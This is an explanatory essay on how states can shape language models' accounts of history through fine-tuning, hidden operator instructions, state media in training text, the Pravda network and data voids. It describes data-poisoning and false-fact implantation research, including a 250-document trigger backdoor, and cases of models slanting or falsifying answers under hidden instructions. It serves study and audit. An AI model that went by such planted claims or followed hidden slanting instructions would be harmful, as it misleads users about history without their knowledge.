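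Experiments of this kind typically use tens of thousands of documents for each claim. Writing that many would be a great deal of work for a ministry's staff, but a language model can produce them cheaply. Forty thousand documents of 500 words each come to 20 million words, a tiny fraction of the trillions in a modern pretraining collection.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly such claims take hold. The tests checked whether a model used the implanted claim in questions several logical steps away, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled the activity for facts learned normally. Claims implanted by training on documents often passed. Giving the model an instruction, or directly editing a few selected weights, did not implant a claim deeply. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were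 brittle even after training on documents, and the researchers could still distinguish them from genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity.

If historical claims follow the same pattern, it would be easier to make a model deny an obscure massacre than a famous one. A model trained on little text about a village killing in the 1950s has learned few facts that conflict with a false account of it. A developer who wanted the model to deny the Second World War would have to contradict much of what it learned about the twentieth century.

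Other training is less thorough. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was writing about character, not history, so his remark doesn't contradict the experiments with implanted facts. But political training in Chinese models looks similarly patchy. The research project SpeechMap tested Qwen3 in May 2025 and found thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English, and less consistent censorship in Finnish, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Ozerov found that Chinese models typically leaned less towards official positions when they ran inside software for coding agents.

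DeepSeek trained a version of Llama, an American model, to imitate its own R1. Casademunt and colleagues also found that this version produced falsehoods at a significantly lower rate than R1, possibly because Llama was uncensored to begin with. A state that trained a model on approved sample answers would probably have to check it in many languages and uses before trusting it. Training on large numbers of false documents might change a model more consistently.

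### What an instruction can do

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still instruct it to write a false history. The largest test of how models respond to such requests is HistoricalMisinfo, for which Ortu and colleagues collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. They paired each event with a factual account and a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted.

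The researchers turned every event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a museum label, a textbook chapter and a social media post, which gave 5,500 prompts. They also wrote a second set that explicitly told the model to adopt the distorted version. Three language models acted as judges and decided by majority whether each response was closer to the factual account. The table gives the percentages that were not:

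| Model | Neutral request | Distorted version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Models from the United States, China and France could all be made to depart from the factual account. The two American ones, Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, departed from it slightly less often, but still did so in more than four out of five cases.

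The percentages for neutral requests include ordinary mistakes. One prompt asked for a museum label about a serious industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The intended event was the nuclear waste tank explosion in the Urals that Soviet officials covered up, but a model described a burst dam that had swept away villages. No government ever promoted that story, so this invented answer is not evidence that anyone has rewritten history.

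Averages over 45 countries can also hide a change confined to a few subjects. Qwen3-32B scored only slightly worse than GPT-4.1-mini on neutral requests, although it is one of the two models that Casademunt and colleagues found to give false answers about sensitive Chinese subjects.

HistoricalMisinfo has other limits. Ortu and colleagues tested medium-sized models, which may comply more readily than the strongest ones. No professional historians helped to compile the accounts, and 84% of the events come from seven countries. When the prompts asked GPT-4.1-mini for the distorted version, two judges classed about 72% of its responses as non-factual, but the third classed about 90% that way. An answer that only presented opposing arguments, as the user had requested, could also count against the model.

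In these tests, the user already knew about the distorted version and asked for it. Such a user may want a propaganda poster for a history lesson and isn't deceived by getting one. An ordinary reader is in danger when an operator gives the model the same instruction without the reader seeing it. Ortu and colleagues did not test hidden instructions, but a model would probably follow many of them, because it receives the operator's text and the user's text as one sequence.

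Other experiments gave models instructions as an operator would, including the one that slanted GPT-4o's summaries of the Seattle strike. Ozerov used a single line telling models where they were working, with no order to slant anything. Some gave answers more favourable to China when told they were at a company in mainland China than when told they were at one in the United States.

### Retraining open models to restore answers

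People can also retrain an open-weight model to undo what its developer did. In October 2026 Interpretic AI released a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B. The company had tested both versions in Chinese on Pan and Xu's 145 questions about Chinese politics, 113 of which it treated as sensitive. Another language model rated 98 of the original's answers to the sensitive questions (87%) as censored, compared with four of the modified version's.

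The same month, Hirundo, a company that sells corrections to language models, released a modified version of Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on the company's own set of 500 questions.

These are large improvements, but both companies were testing their own products, and by 1 November nobody else appeared to have repeated either test. Interpretic AI hasn't published a paper or the code for its method. It also cautions that a substantive answer can be wrong, so although only four of the 113 answers were censored, the other 109 were not necessarily accurate. Hirundo calls its modified model "Westernized", which raises the concern that a company can replace a Chinese slant with an American one.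 A model changed in this way would get a perfect score on a test that checks only for Chinese propaganda.

Another attempt on Qwen3.8-27B mostly failed. FriendliAI's page *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* describes a small set of add-on weights that one developer trained, and lists results on 29 test items. Training on a collection of examples had brought a model from the earlier Qwen 3.6 line to 28 out of 29, but the same examples raised Qwen3.8 only from 17 to 19. It failed every time on several items about the Tiananmen crackdown, the photograph of the man before the tanks, and Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader who fell from power in 1989. The test is small, so this is weak evidence that a method that works on one version may not work on the next. Interpretic AI got a much better result on the same model with what it describes only as a "targeted weight edit".

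Retraining a model for another purpose doesn't reliably restore answers either. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies kept Chinese political positions. Ozerov reports that some Qwen versions retrained to reduce the official slant still showed it at times. "Uncensored" versions, whose makers mainly removed refusals, may answer more questions but still give the approved account.

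### Substitution on the four measures

Replacing one account with another costs the state little directly because, as with refusals, companies do the work. Writing the approved account takes more effort than adding a name to a list of forbidden words, but another language model can do most of the writing. The developer of the Qwen 3.6 add-on changed a model's answers about Tiananmen with a set of chosen examples, and a ministry could do the same in the other direction. An instruction costs almost nothing once the state controls the operator. The continuing expense is again testing new models.

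Substitution can reach people who never ask about a forbidden subject and so would never run into a refusal. Kimi's user, for example, had asked about Australia. CBS News reports that Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times, although downloads don't measure the number of readers, and a single company may download the same model many times. Substitution also gives readers a replacement account, in their own language and in reply to their exact question, whereas deleting articles from a database only leaves a gap.

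A single reader has almost no way to see the change, but researchers can ask the same question in another language or about another country, and they can look for stock phrases, such as the "win-win cooperation" that CEIAS found repeatedly. An open-weight model is easier to examine than an online journal database, because researchers can keep a copy and test it for years. They can't do this with hidden instructions, which an operator can remove before an audit and restore the next day.

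How easily anyone can restore the documented account depends on who runs the model. A university outside China can choose another model or retrain an open-weight copy, which is easier because the model still stores the facts. But the corrected copy does not help people who use the original, and a public service in mainland China could not lawfully offer the restored answers. Readers who were given the false account are harder to correct than the model because they have to unlearn it, unlike people who were refused an answer.

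## Shaping the text that models learn from

A state can fine-tune a model or write its hidden instructions only if it controls whoever builds or runs the model. The Chinese government has that control over Alibaba but not over OpenAI or Anthropic. But all three companies train their models on text from the web, and states publish and delete a great deal of that text. A state can therefore affect a foreign chatbot's answers without contacting its developer, and perhaps without meaning to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six linked studies in *Nature*, provides the main evidence.

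### Adding, removing and selecting text

Anyone with a website can add to the text that models learn from, but a government that runs a national press can add far more than most. If a ministry scripts a story for newspaper readers and a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) saves the page, the story may be used to train a model. The ministry meant to influence what people believe, and that purpose separates rewriting from neglect, even if nobody there thought about chatbots.

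Censors can order site owners to remove text, but a crawler may already have copied it. By February 2024, Common Crawl, a public archive from which many developers take training text, had collected text from more than 250 billion web pages over 17 years. Some of the judgments that Chinese courts took offline may survive there, but the archive won't contain text that nobody dared to publish. Crawlers also miss text for reasons unrelated to politics. Waight and colleagues point out that independent newspapers put articles behind paywalls to earn money, while state-owned outlets often leave theirs free. This increases the share of state text in what crawlers can read.

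Developers choose which sites, languages and subjects go into the training data. They always do this deliberately, but usually to improve quality and without thinking about history. A state can also dictate the selection, as China does in its 2025 standard on which sources providers should reject.

### Scripted news in Chinese training text

Waight and colleagues first looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public training collection that other researchers had built from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

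To find copies, they compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents. Their measure, cosine similarity, ranges from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for the same sequences in the same proportions. They counted a pair as a match at 0.2 or above, which is low enough to allow for the adverts and menus around an article on a web page.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the average rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had spread to places where a reader or a developer's filter would be less likely to recognise it.

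The matching documents outnumber those from the Chinese Wikipedia site by about 41 to one, but this compares copies from anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. A fairer comparison that includes copies of Wikipedia text still gives a large ratio of 12 to one.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether their models had memorised the state's phrases. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were most typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced nearly the same last ten. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state's wording was almost certainly in the models' training text, though memorising a phrase need not affect how a model answers a question.

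### A model retrained on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had read very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One read news articles that the government had scripted.
- One read unscripted articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years.
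- One read ordinary Chinese web text, without any documents that matched state-coordinated media.

They fine-tuned every version in English in the same way, so that it could answer questions, and then asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 trained without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text made no difference, GPT-4o would judge the new answer more favourable about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80% when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

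The researchers give one example of how the answers changed after 64,000 documents:

| Extra text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

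The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result. Both kinds of article came from controlled media and covered similar events, so the government's own wording probably had an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese news. The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese, and weakest in Korean, whose writing shares fewer tokens with Chinese than Japanese does.

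The effect may be smaller in a commercial model than in this experiment. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, and the text a model is trained on last probably influences it more. Its training data also included little other Chinese text that could dilute their influence. The researchers repeated the test with the later Llama 3.1, but they present the results only as showing a plausible mechanism, because they don't know how closely their method resembles commercial training.

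### The same question in Chinese and English

A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when the question is in Chinese, so if state-coordinated media has influenced a commercial model, its Chinese answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government than its English ones. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the original language of either answer. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

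The researchers then used language models as judges, which let them test more models and questions. The Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the newer GPT-4o. The gap was bigger for the better model in each pair, so improving a model's general ability doesn't seem to remove it. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

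The pattern was the same with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, which came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In the ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests in Chinese were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a text for work, and 30% were for information or opinions.

The last of the six studies covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models a total of 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in each country's own language. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the local-language answers were about the same or slightly less favourable. Answers about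 the United States and China in the same languages did not show this pattern, so the models weren't just more positive about everything in those languages.

These gaps could have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, even if they have never read a scripted article. Developers may also fine-tune their models differently in each language. Waight and colleagues accept that something other than state control could explain the results of each study, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. The Llama experiment supports their argument, because ordinary Chinese web text had less effect than scripted news, but it can't show how much of the gap in GPT-4o came from state media.

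The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. An update on the project's website, *Model Audit*, covers nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the update leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. The original tests kept most of those questions, and a refusal usually lost to a real answer.

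The gap between languages is an incomplete measure, because a model that repeated the official position in every language would show no gap. On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were judged more favourable than its English answers only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable.

### From leaders and institutions to history

The questions in these tests were about leaders, institutions and political systems, and none were about what happened in Beijing in June 1989 or during the famine of 1959–61. The judges decided which answer was more favourable but did not compare the answers' accuracy, and a more favourable answer can still be true.

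There are still reasons to expect some effect on history. The researchers' keywords included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who died in 1976 and 1997, and documents that mentioned them matched state-coordinated media more often than average. Much of what people write about either man concerns the past, so models have probably been trained on plenty of officially worded history. Assessing Mao's rule also takes the same kind of judgement as assessing Xi's. The effect is more likely to appear in emphasis and tone than in dates or names, so an answer would be sanitised rather than fully false.

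The effect should also depend on the event. Tiananmen is well documented in English, and a model can apply some of what it learned in one language to another. An event that people have written about mainly in Turkmen, in a country where the state controls the press, is much more exposed to this kind of influence. Waight and colleagues expect influence to be greatest where an institution produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent words, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. These are inferences, since the studies did not test historical events.

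Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", but they worry that governments now have a reason to exert it deliberately.

### The Pravda network and data voids

Russia may already be trying to shape the text that models learn from. In a report for NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) described a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites republish Russian state media and pro-government blogs, and hardly anyone reads them. According to Riddle Russia, a website about Russian affairs, the American Sunlight Project concluded from the lack of readers that the network's real purpose was to get propaganda into AI training data, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming". This is weak evidence,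 because a network could also publish in bulk to impress whoever pays for it.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. They debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*.

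A month later, a second audit produced a much lower figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard deliberately includes loaded prompts. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends them on the grounds that some users want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe, and others want help spreading falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues borrowed five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 14 of the 34 references to Pravda. Five prompts of their own, which closely followed obscure Pravda stories, produced the other 20. Three prompts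 about well-known falsehoods that the mainstream press had debunked produced none in 96 answers.

The counting also differed. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard counted some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They also complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts, which makes the 33% hard to check.

Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations for why chatbots cite Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, because they would expect a groomed chatbot to cite Pravda on all kinds of subjects, not only on obscure ones. But a data void contains no falsehood until somebody publishes one, and a network with millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. The audit is good evidence that Pravda did not displace well-documented accounts. It also suggests that Pravda can influence an answer when little else has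 been written on the subject, though Alyukov and colleagues warn that their sample was small.

Neither audit isolated what the models had learned in training. Chatbots can also find Pravda articles by searching the web, and NewsGuard's report refers to their "retrieved data". A developer can block a site from a chatbot's searches fairly easily, but it can't take text out of a model's weights in the same way.

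*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a disinformation research group at the Atlantic Council, examined training data directly and found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. One monthly release of Common Crawl holds about 2 billion items, so 40,000 would be one in 50,000 of that release. By comparison, state-coordinated wording appeared in about one in 60 of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. A domestic press that has published for decades contributes far more than a large number of recent articles abroad, although Pravda's share may be larger in languages with less text.

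DFRLab could not test whether models had memorised Pravda articles, because most are newer than the training data of Llama 3.1 405B, the large open-weight model it used. Tests on older material gave mixed results:

- The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.
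- It reproduced nothing from "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced none of the articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's program does not run, so it had saved empty pages.

Text in a web archive may not get into a model, because developers filter what they take. The Glassbridge operators also lost most of their potential influence through an unrelated choice about web design.

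Three audits in 2026 help to settle the dispute about chatbots, although they too mostly measured what chatbots find on the web. The British think tank Demos conducted one, which is described in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Дослідження* (2026). NPR worked with NewsGuard on the second, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The third is the Global Disinformation Index (GDI)'s *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

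| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 claims spread by Pravda | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda claims, some obscure and some well known | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos (InternetUA), July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | About 17% supported the claim |
| NPR, August 2026 | 15 recent claims from Russia, China and Iran | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
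| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in known data voids | About 70% repeated the claim |

GDI's 70% is high because GDI chose only subjects that mainstream sources had barely covered. The figure also includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers to these questions. One of Mistral's answers, for example, falsely stated that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village.

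The audits support the data-void explanation more than the idea that Russia has corrupted chatbots generally. NPR also found that chatbots challenged false claims more often than the first page of search results did. A data void is still useful to a state. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that chatbots gave inaccurate answers more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

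These audits covered recent news, but the finding again suggests that obscure historical events are easier to falsify than famous ones. A state could also create a void itself by deleting records or keeping archives closed, then fill it with its own account. Other people can fill a void too. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers if they get into its training data.

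### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab also cites an October 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents could compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. If 250 documents could also change a model's answers about June 1989, a state would need very few resources to rewrite history this way.

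But the study only trained models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. The phrase hardly appeared anywhere else in the training text, so almost nothing else taught the models to respond to it differently. A false account of a real event has to compete with every other account of that event in the training text.

The imaginary collection of a thousand passages about the army entering Beijing makes the difference clear. A hundred of them describe the restoration of order, so the model gives that version a probability of 0.1. Suppose a government adds 250 more passages with the same version. There are now 350 out of 1,250, and the probability rises to 0.28. The effect depends on how much text there was to begin with:

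| Passages before the addition | Probability of the government's version before | After 250 more passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

(The numbers are invented. A real model also learns from text about related events, and its developer may filter out some of the additions or change its answers later by fine-tuning.)

A small amount of planted text could therefore matter in a data void, where little else has been written, but hardly at all for a famous event. Consistent with this, the experiments that implanted false facts in models typically used tens of thousands of documents for each claim.

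### Text written by other models

Language models make it cheap to write that many documents. NewsGuard says Pravda's 3.6 million articles, many AI-generated, spread 207 false claims. If every article had carried one of those claims, each claim would have appeared about 17,400 times, close to the number of documents used in the implanting experiments. The true figure is probably much lower, because much of what the sites republish is ordinary pro-government news.

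A model's answers can also end up in the training text of later models without anyone planning it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for an essay about the spring of 1989, get a sanitised account and post it on a school website. A crawler could then copy the page, with no sign that a model wrote the essay or what instructions the model was following. Half of the political requests in the Chinese conversations that Waight and colleagues studied asked for a piece of writing, so people have plenty of such text they could publish.

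Suppose people post a thousand passages from a fine-tuned model that gives the official version 99% of the time. If a developer adds them to the original thousand, of which 100 give the official version, the total rises to 1,090 of 2,000. A second model trained on this text could then give the official version about 55% of the time instead of 10%, even though its developer never agreed to promote it. How often this happens is hard to measure, because developers can't reliably tell which pages a model wrote.

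False claims can also spread to sites that developers are more likely to trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among the sources cited in Wikipedia articles. A developer that blocks every Pravda site would still collect those articles.

### Leaving text out

A developer can remove a subject from a collection of text before training a model on it. Tilde, a Latvian company, removed some Russian text when it built TildeOpen, an EU-funded open-weight model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters, one of which removed websites on blocklists, including the Pravda network and Russian state media under EU sanctions. Tilde regarded compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation.

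Tilde chose the other filter itself. Software sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by their vocabulary, and the company removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Tilde argued that Russian law punishes people who contradict the state on some of these subjects, so Russian text about them mostly gives one view. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine, for instance, can lead to 15 years in prison.

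Tilde was trying to keep a state's version of events out of its model, and it published what it did and why. But the filter selected documents by subject rather than accuracy, so it would have removed a Russian dissident's essay on Stalin's purges along with an official one. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss social and cultural nuances as a result.

The filter's effect on the model's answers is unknown because Tilde did not test the model for political bias and could not afford to train a second model on the unfiltered text for comparison. Such experiments are rare because they are expensive. Waight and colleagues retrained an existing model because building many from scratch on different mixtures of text would have cost too much.

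Models trained only on text written before a certain year are the clearest examples of what leaving text out can do. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained only on text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained only on text written before 1918, the year Poland regained its independence. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946.

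These models differ from the Qwen models that gave false answers about Tiananmen. Researchers could recover many true answers from Qwen because it had learned the facts in pretraining, but no method can recover facts about the Second World War from talkie, which never learned them. Instructions and fine-tuning are poor substitutes for leaving text out. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a modern model did not write convincingly in the style of an earlier period when given examples, and that fine-tuned versions fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The researchers tentatively concluded that a model may have to be trained on old texts from the start.

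A state that wanted to remove one event would have a harder task than the builders of these models, who could sort documents by date. Even then, later knowledge can slip in. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their collection extensively, restricted the replies in their fine-tuning examples to words from historical documents, and wrote a test covering 2,344 events to check that the model kept to its cut-off. References to the events of June 1989 in Tiananmen Square appear in biographies, novels, song lyrics and diplomatic histories in dozens of languages. A filter based on the date or the name of the square would miss many of them, and a broader one would remove a great deal about modern China.

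A model with gaps in its training data may also invent an answer instead of repeating the official one. This may be why a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. A state that wants people to believe its account would need to add text as well as remove it.

### Training text on the four measures

A state with a large press can add text to training data at no extra cost, because it already publishes the articles for human readers. Publishing large amounts of text specifically to influence models is also fairly cheap, but the state can't be sure that the text will reach any particular model or change its answers as intended. A government that doesn't control the developers would find it nearly impossible to remove an event from all of their training data. A government that does control them can order them to filter out the event, which costs little but is hard to do completely.

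A state can add text to the data that models learn from to reach users of models it doesn't own or regulate, whom it can't reach through refusals and fine-tuning in its own companies' models. The added text has the strongest effect on answers in the state's own language. For China, the users within reach include Chinese speakers in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States who use ChatGPT to avoid Chinese censorship.

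Users have almost no chance of noticing a slant in a model's answer, because the answer comes from a foreign company with no apparent reason to flatter Beijing and doesn't name a state newspaper as its source. Researchers can search public collections of training text and compare a model's answers in different languages, but developers keep most commercial training data secret. Even when researchers find a slant, they may be unable to tell whether a government intended it. A deleted journal article or a banned keyword is much clearer evidence of a censor.

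A user who knows English and suspects that an answer is slanted can ask the same question in English. Developers can filter out text known to come from a state before they train their next model. DFRLab says that a model that has already learned from such text can only be fixed by complete retraining. That is probably too strong, since companies have changed many of Qwen's answers with a small amount of further training. But developers have to know which answers are wrong before they can correct them, and neither filtering nor retraining can supply accounts that people were not free to write.

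## How states influence models they do not own

A state that publishes text for foreign models to learn from cannot know what they will learn from it. It has more direct influence if the company that makes a model wants something from it, such as access to customers in its territory or a government contract. It may also have influence without dealing with the company, because businesses abroad sometimes build on models that already follow the state's rules, and developers may avoid subjects that could cause trouble with a government.

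### Bans and market access

China's Interim Measures also apply to foreign companies that offer chatbots in the mainland, as Ito and Takaguchi point out. An American company that wanted Chinese customers would have to uphold the Core Socialist Values, just as Baidu does. But China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so the regulator cannot threaten OpenAI with the loss of legal business there. That threat works better against a company that already has customers in the country.

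In July 2025, prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation into Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, after it replied to some users on the social network X with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A court ordered a block on the offending content. Turkish media reported that Grok had also insulted Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic in 1923. Insulting Atatürk's memory is a crime in Turkey, so prosecutors already have a law they could use against a chatbot's answers about a historical figure.

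Turkey's July 2025 order against Grok concerned vulgar abuse rather than accounts of the past, so it is poor evidence that a ban can change a model's answers about history. A better test would be to check whether Grok's answers in Turkish changed after the order on the mass killing of Armenians that began in 1915, which Turkey denies was a genocide. That would require copies of its answers from before July 2025.

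Cambridge University Press is a clearer example of a company restricting access to history to stay in a market, though it sold journals, not a chatbot. It withdrew the *China Quarterly* articles only for readers in China. A chatbot's operator could likewise limit a change to one country by adding a filter or a hidden instruction for users there. If the developer retrained the model instead, users everywhere would get the altered answers.

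Unlike a court order, a ministry's private request to a company may never become public. Google, Meta and X publish information about government demands to remove content. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, recommends that AI companies do the same for demands that affect their models. The report says it is unclear how these companies respond when a local law conflicts with human rights standards.

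### What US agencies may buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that restricts which language models federal agencies can buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires these models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and to be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

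One of the order's reasons is that an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Such a picture misinforms people about who held power in the eighteenth century, and a government can reasonably refuse to pay for a product that makes mistakes like this. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate the models that private customers use.

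The argument against the order is that officials could use the word "accuracy" to enforce a political view. The order names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and treats the concept of systemic racism as part of it. Suppose an official asks a chatbot why Black families in the United States own fewer homes than white ones. An accurate answer would mention that, from the 1930s, a federal agency refused to insure mortgages in many Black neighbourhoods. A reviewer who objects to the concept of systemic racism might call that answer ideological, although the policy is well documented. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). His administration also took down the panels about slavery in Philadelphia.

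Agencies now apply the order through their contracts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. For every model, an agency must ask for basic documents and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It may also ask for the model's hidden instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. Asking about those changes could help expose foreign censorship. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

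The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes the contract clause the department now uses. Contractors must test their models for political bias, where feasible with pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side. If a contractor fails to correct a problem in time, the department can withhold payment or stop using part of the system. The department's letter repeats the order's words about historical accuracy, but the clause requires only factual, grounded and accurate answers.

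Other agencies have followed. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a revised draft clause that kept the phrase "prioritize historical accuracy" but dropped an earlier reference to DEI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Defense Department sent its own guidance to purchasing officials that October, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

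Whether these rules protect historical accuracy depends on who judges it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors assess their own models and that user complaints mostly go to the vendor. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, also argues that the government isn't enforcing its own standard. After Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll, a coalition of civil society groups warned the budget office about it. The administration nevertheless expanded Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform with more than 3 million users.

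Doubting the Holocaust's death toll is among the clearest failures of historical accuracy. If a vendor kept its contract despite that, the rule was doing little to protect historical accuracy as of March 2026. But officials can still use a vague, seldom-enforced rule to threaten a vendor when they dislike an answer. Hickok reports no case of an agency doing this, and the complaint is that agencies have done too little.

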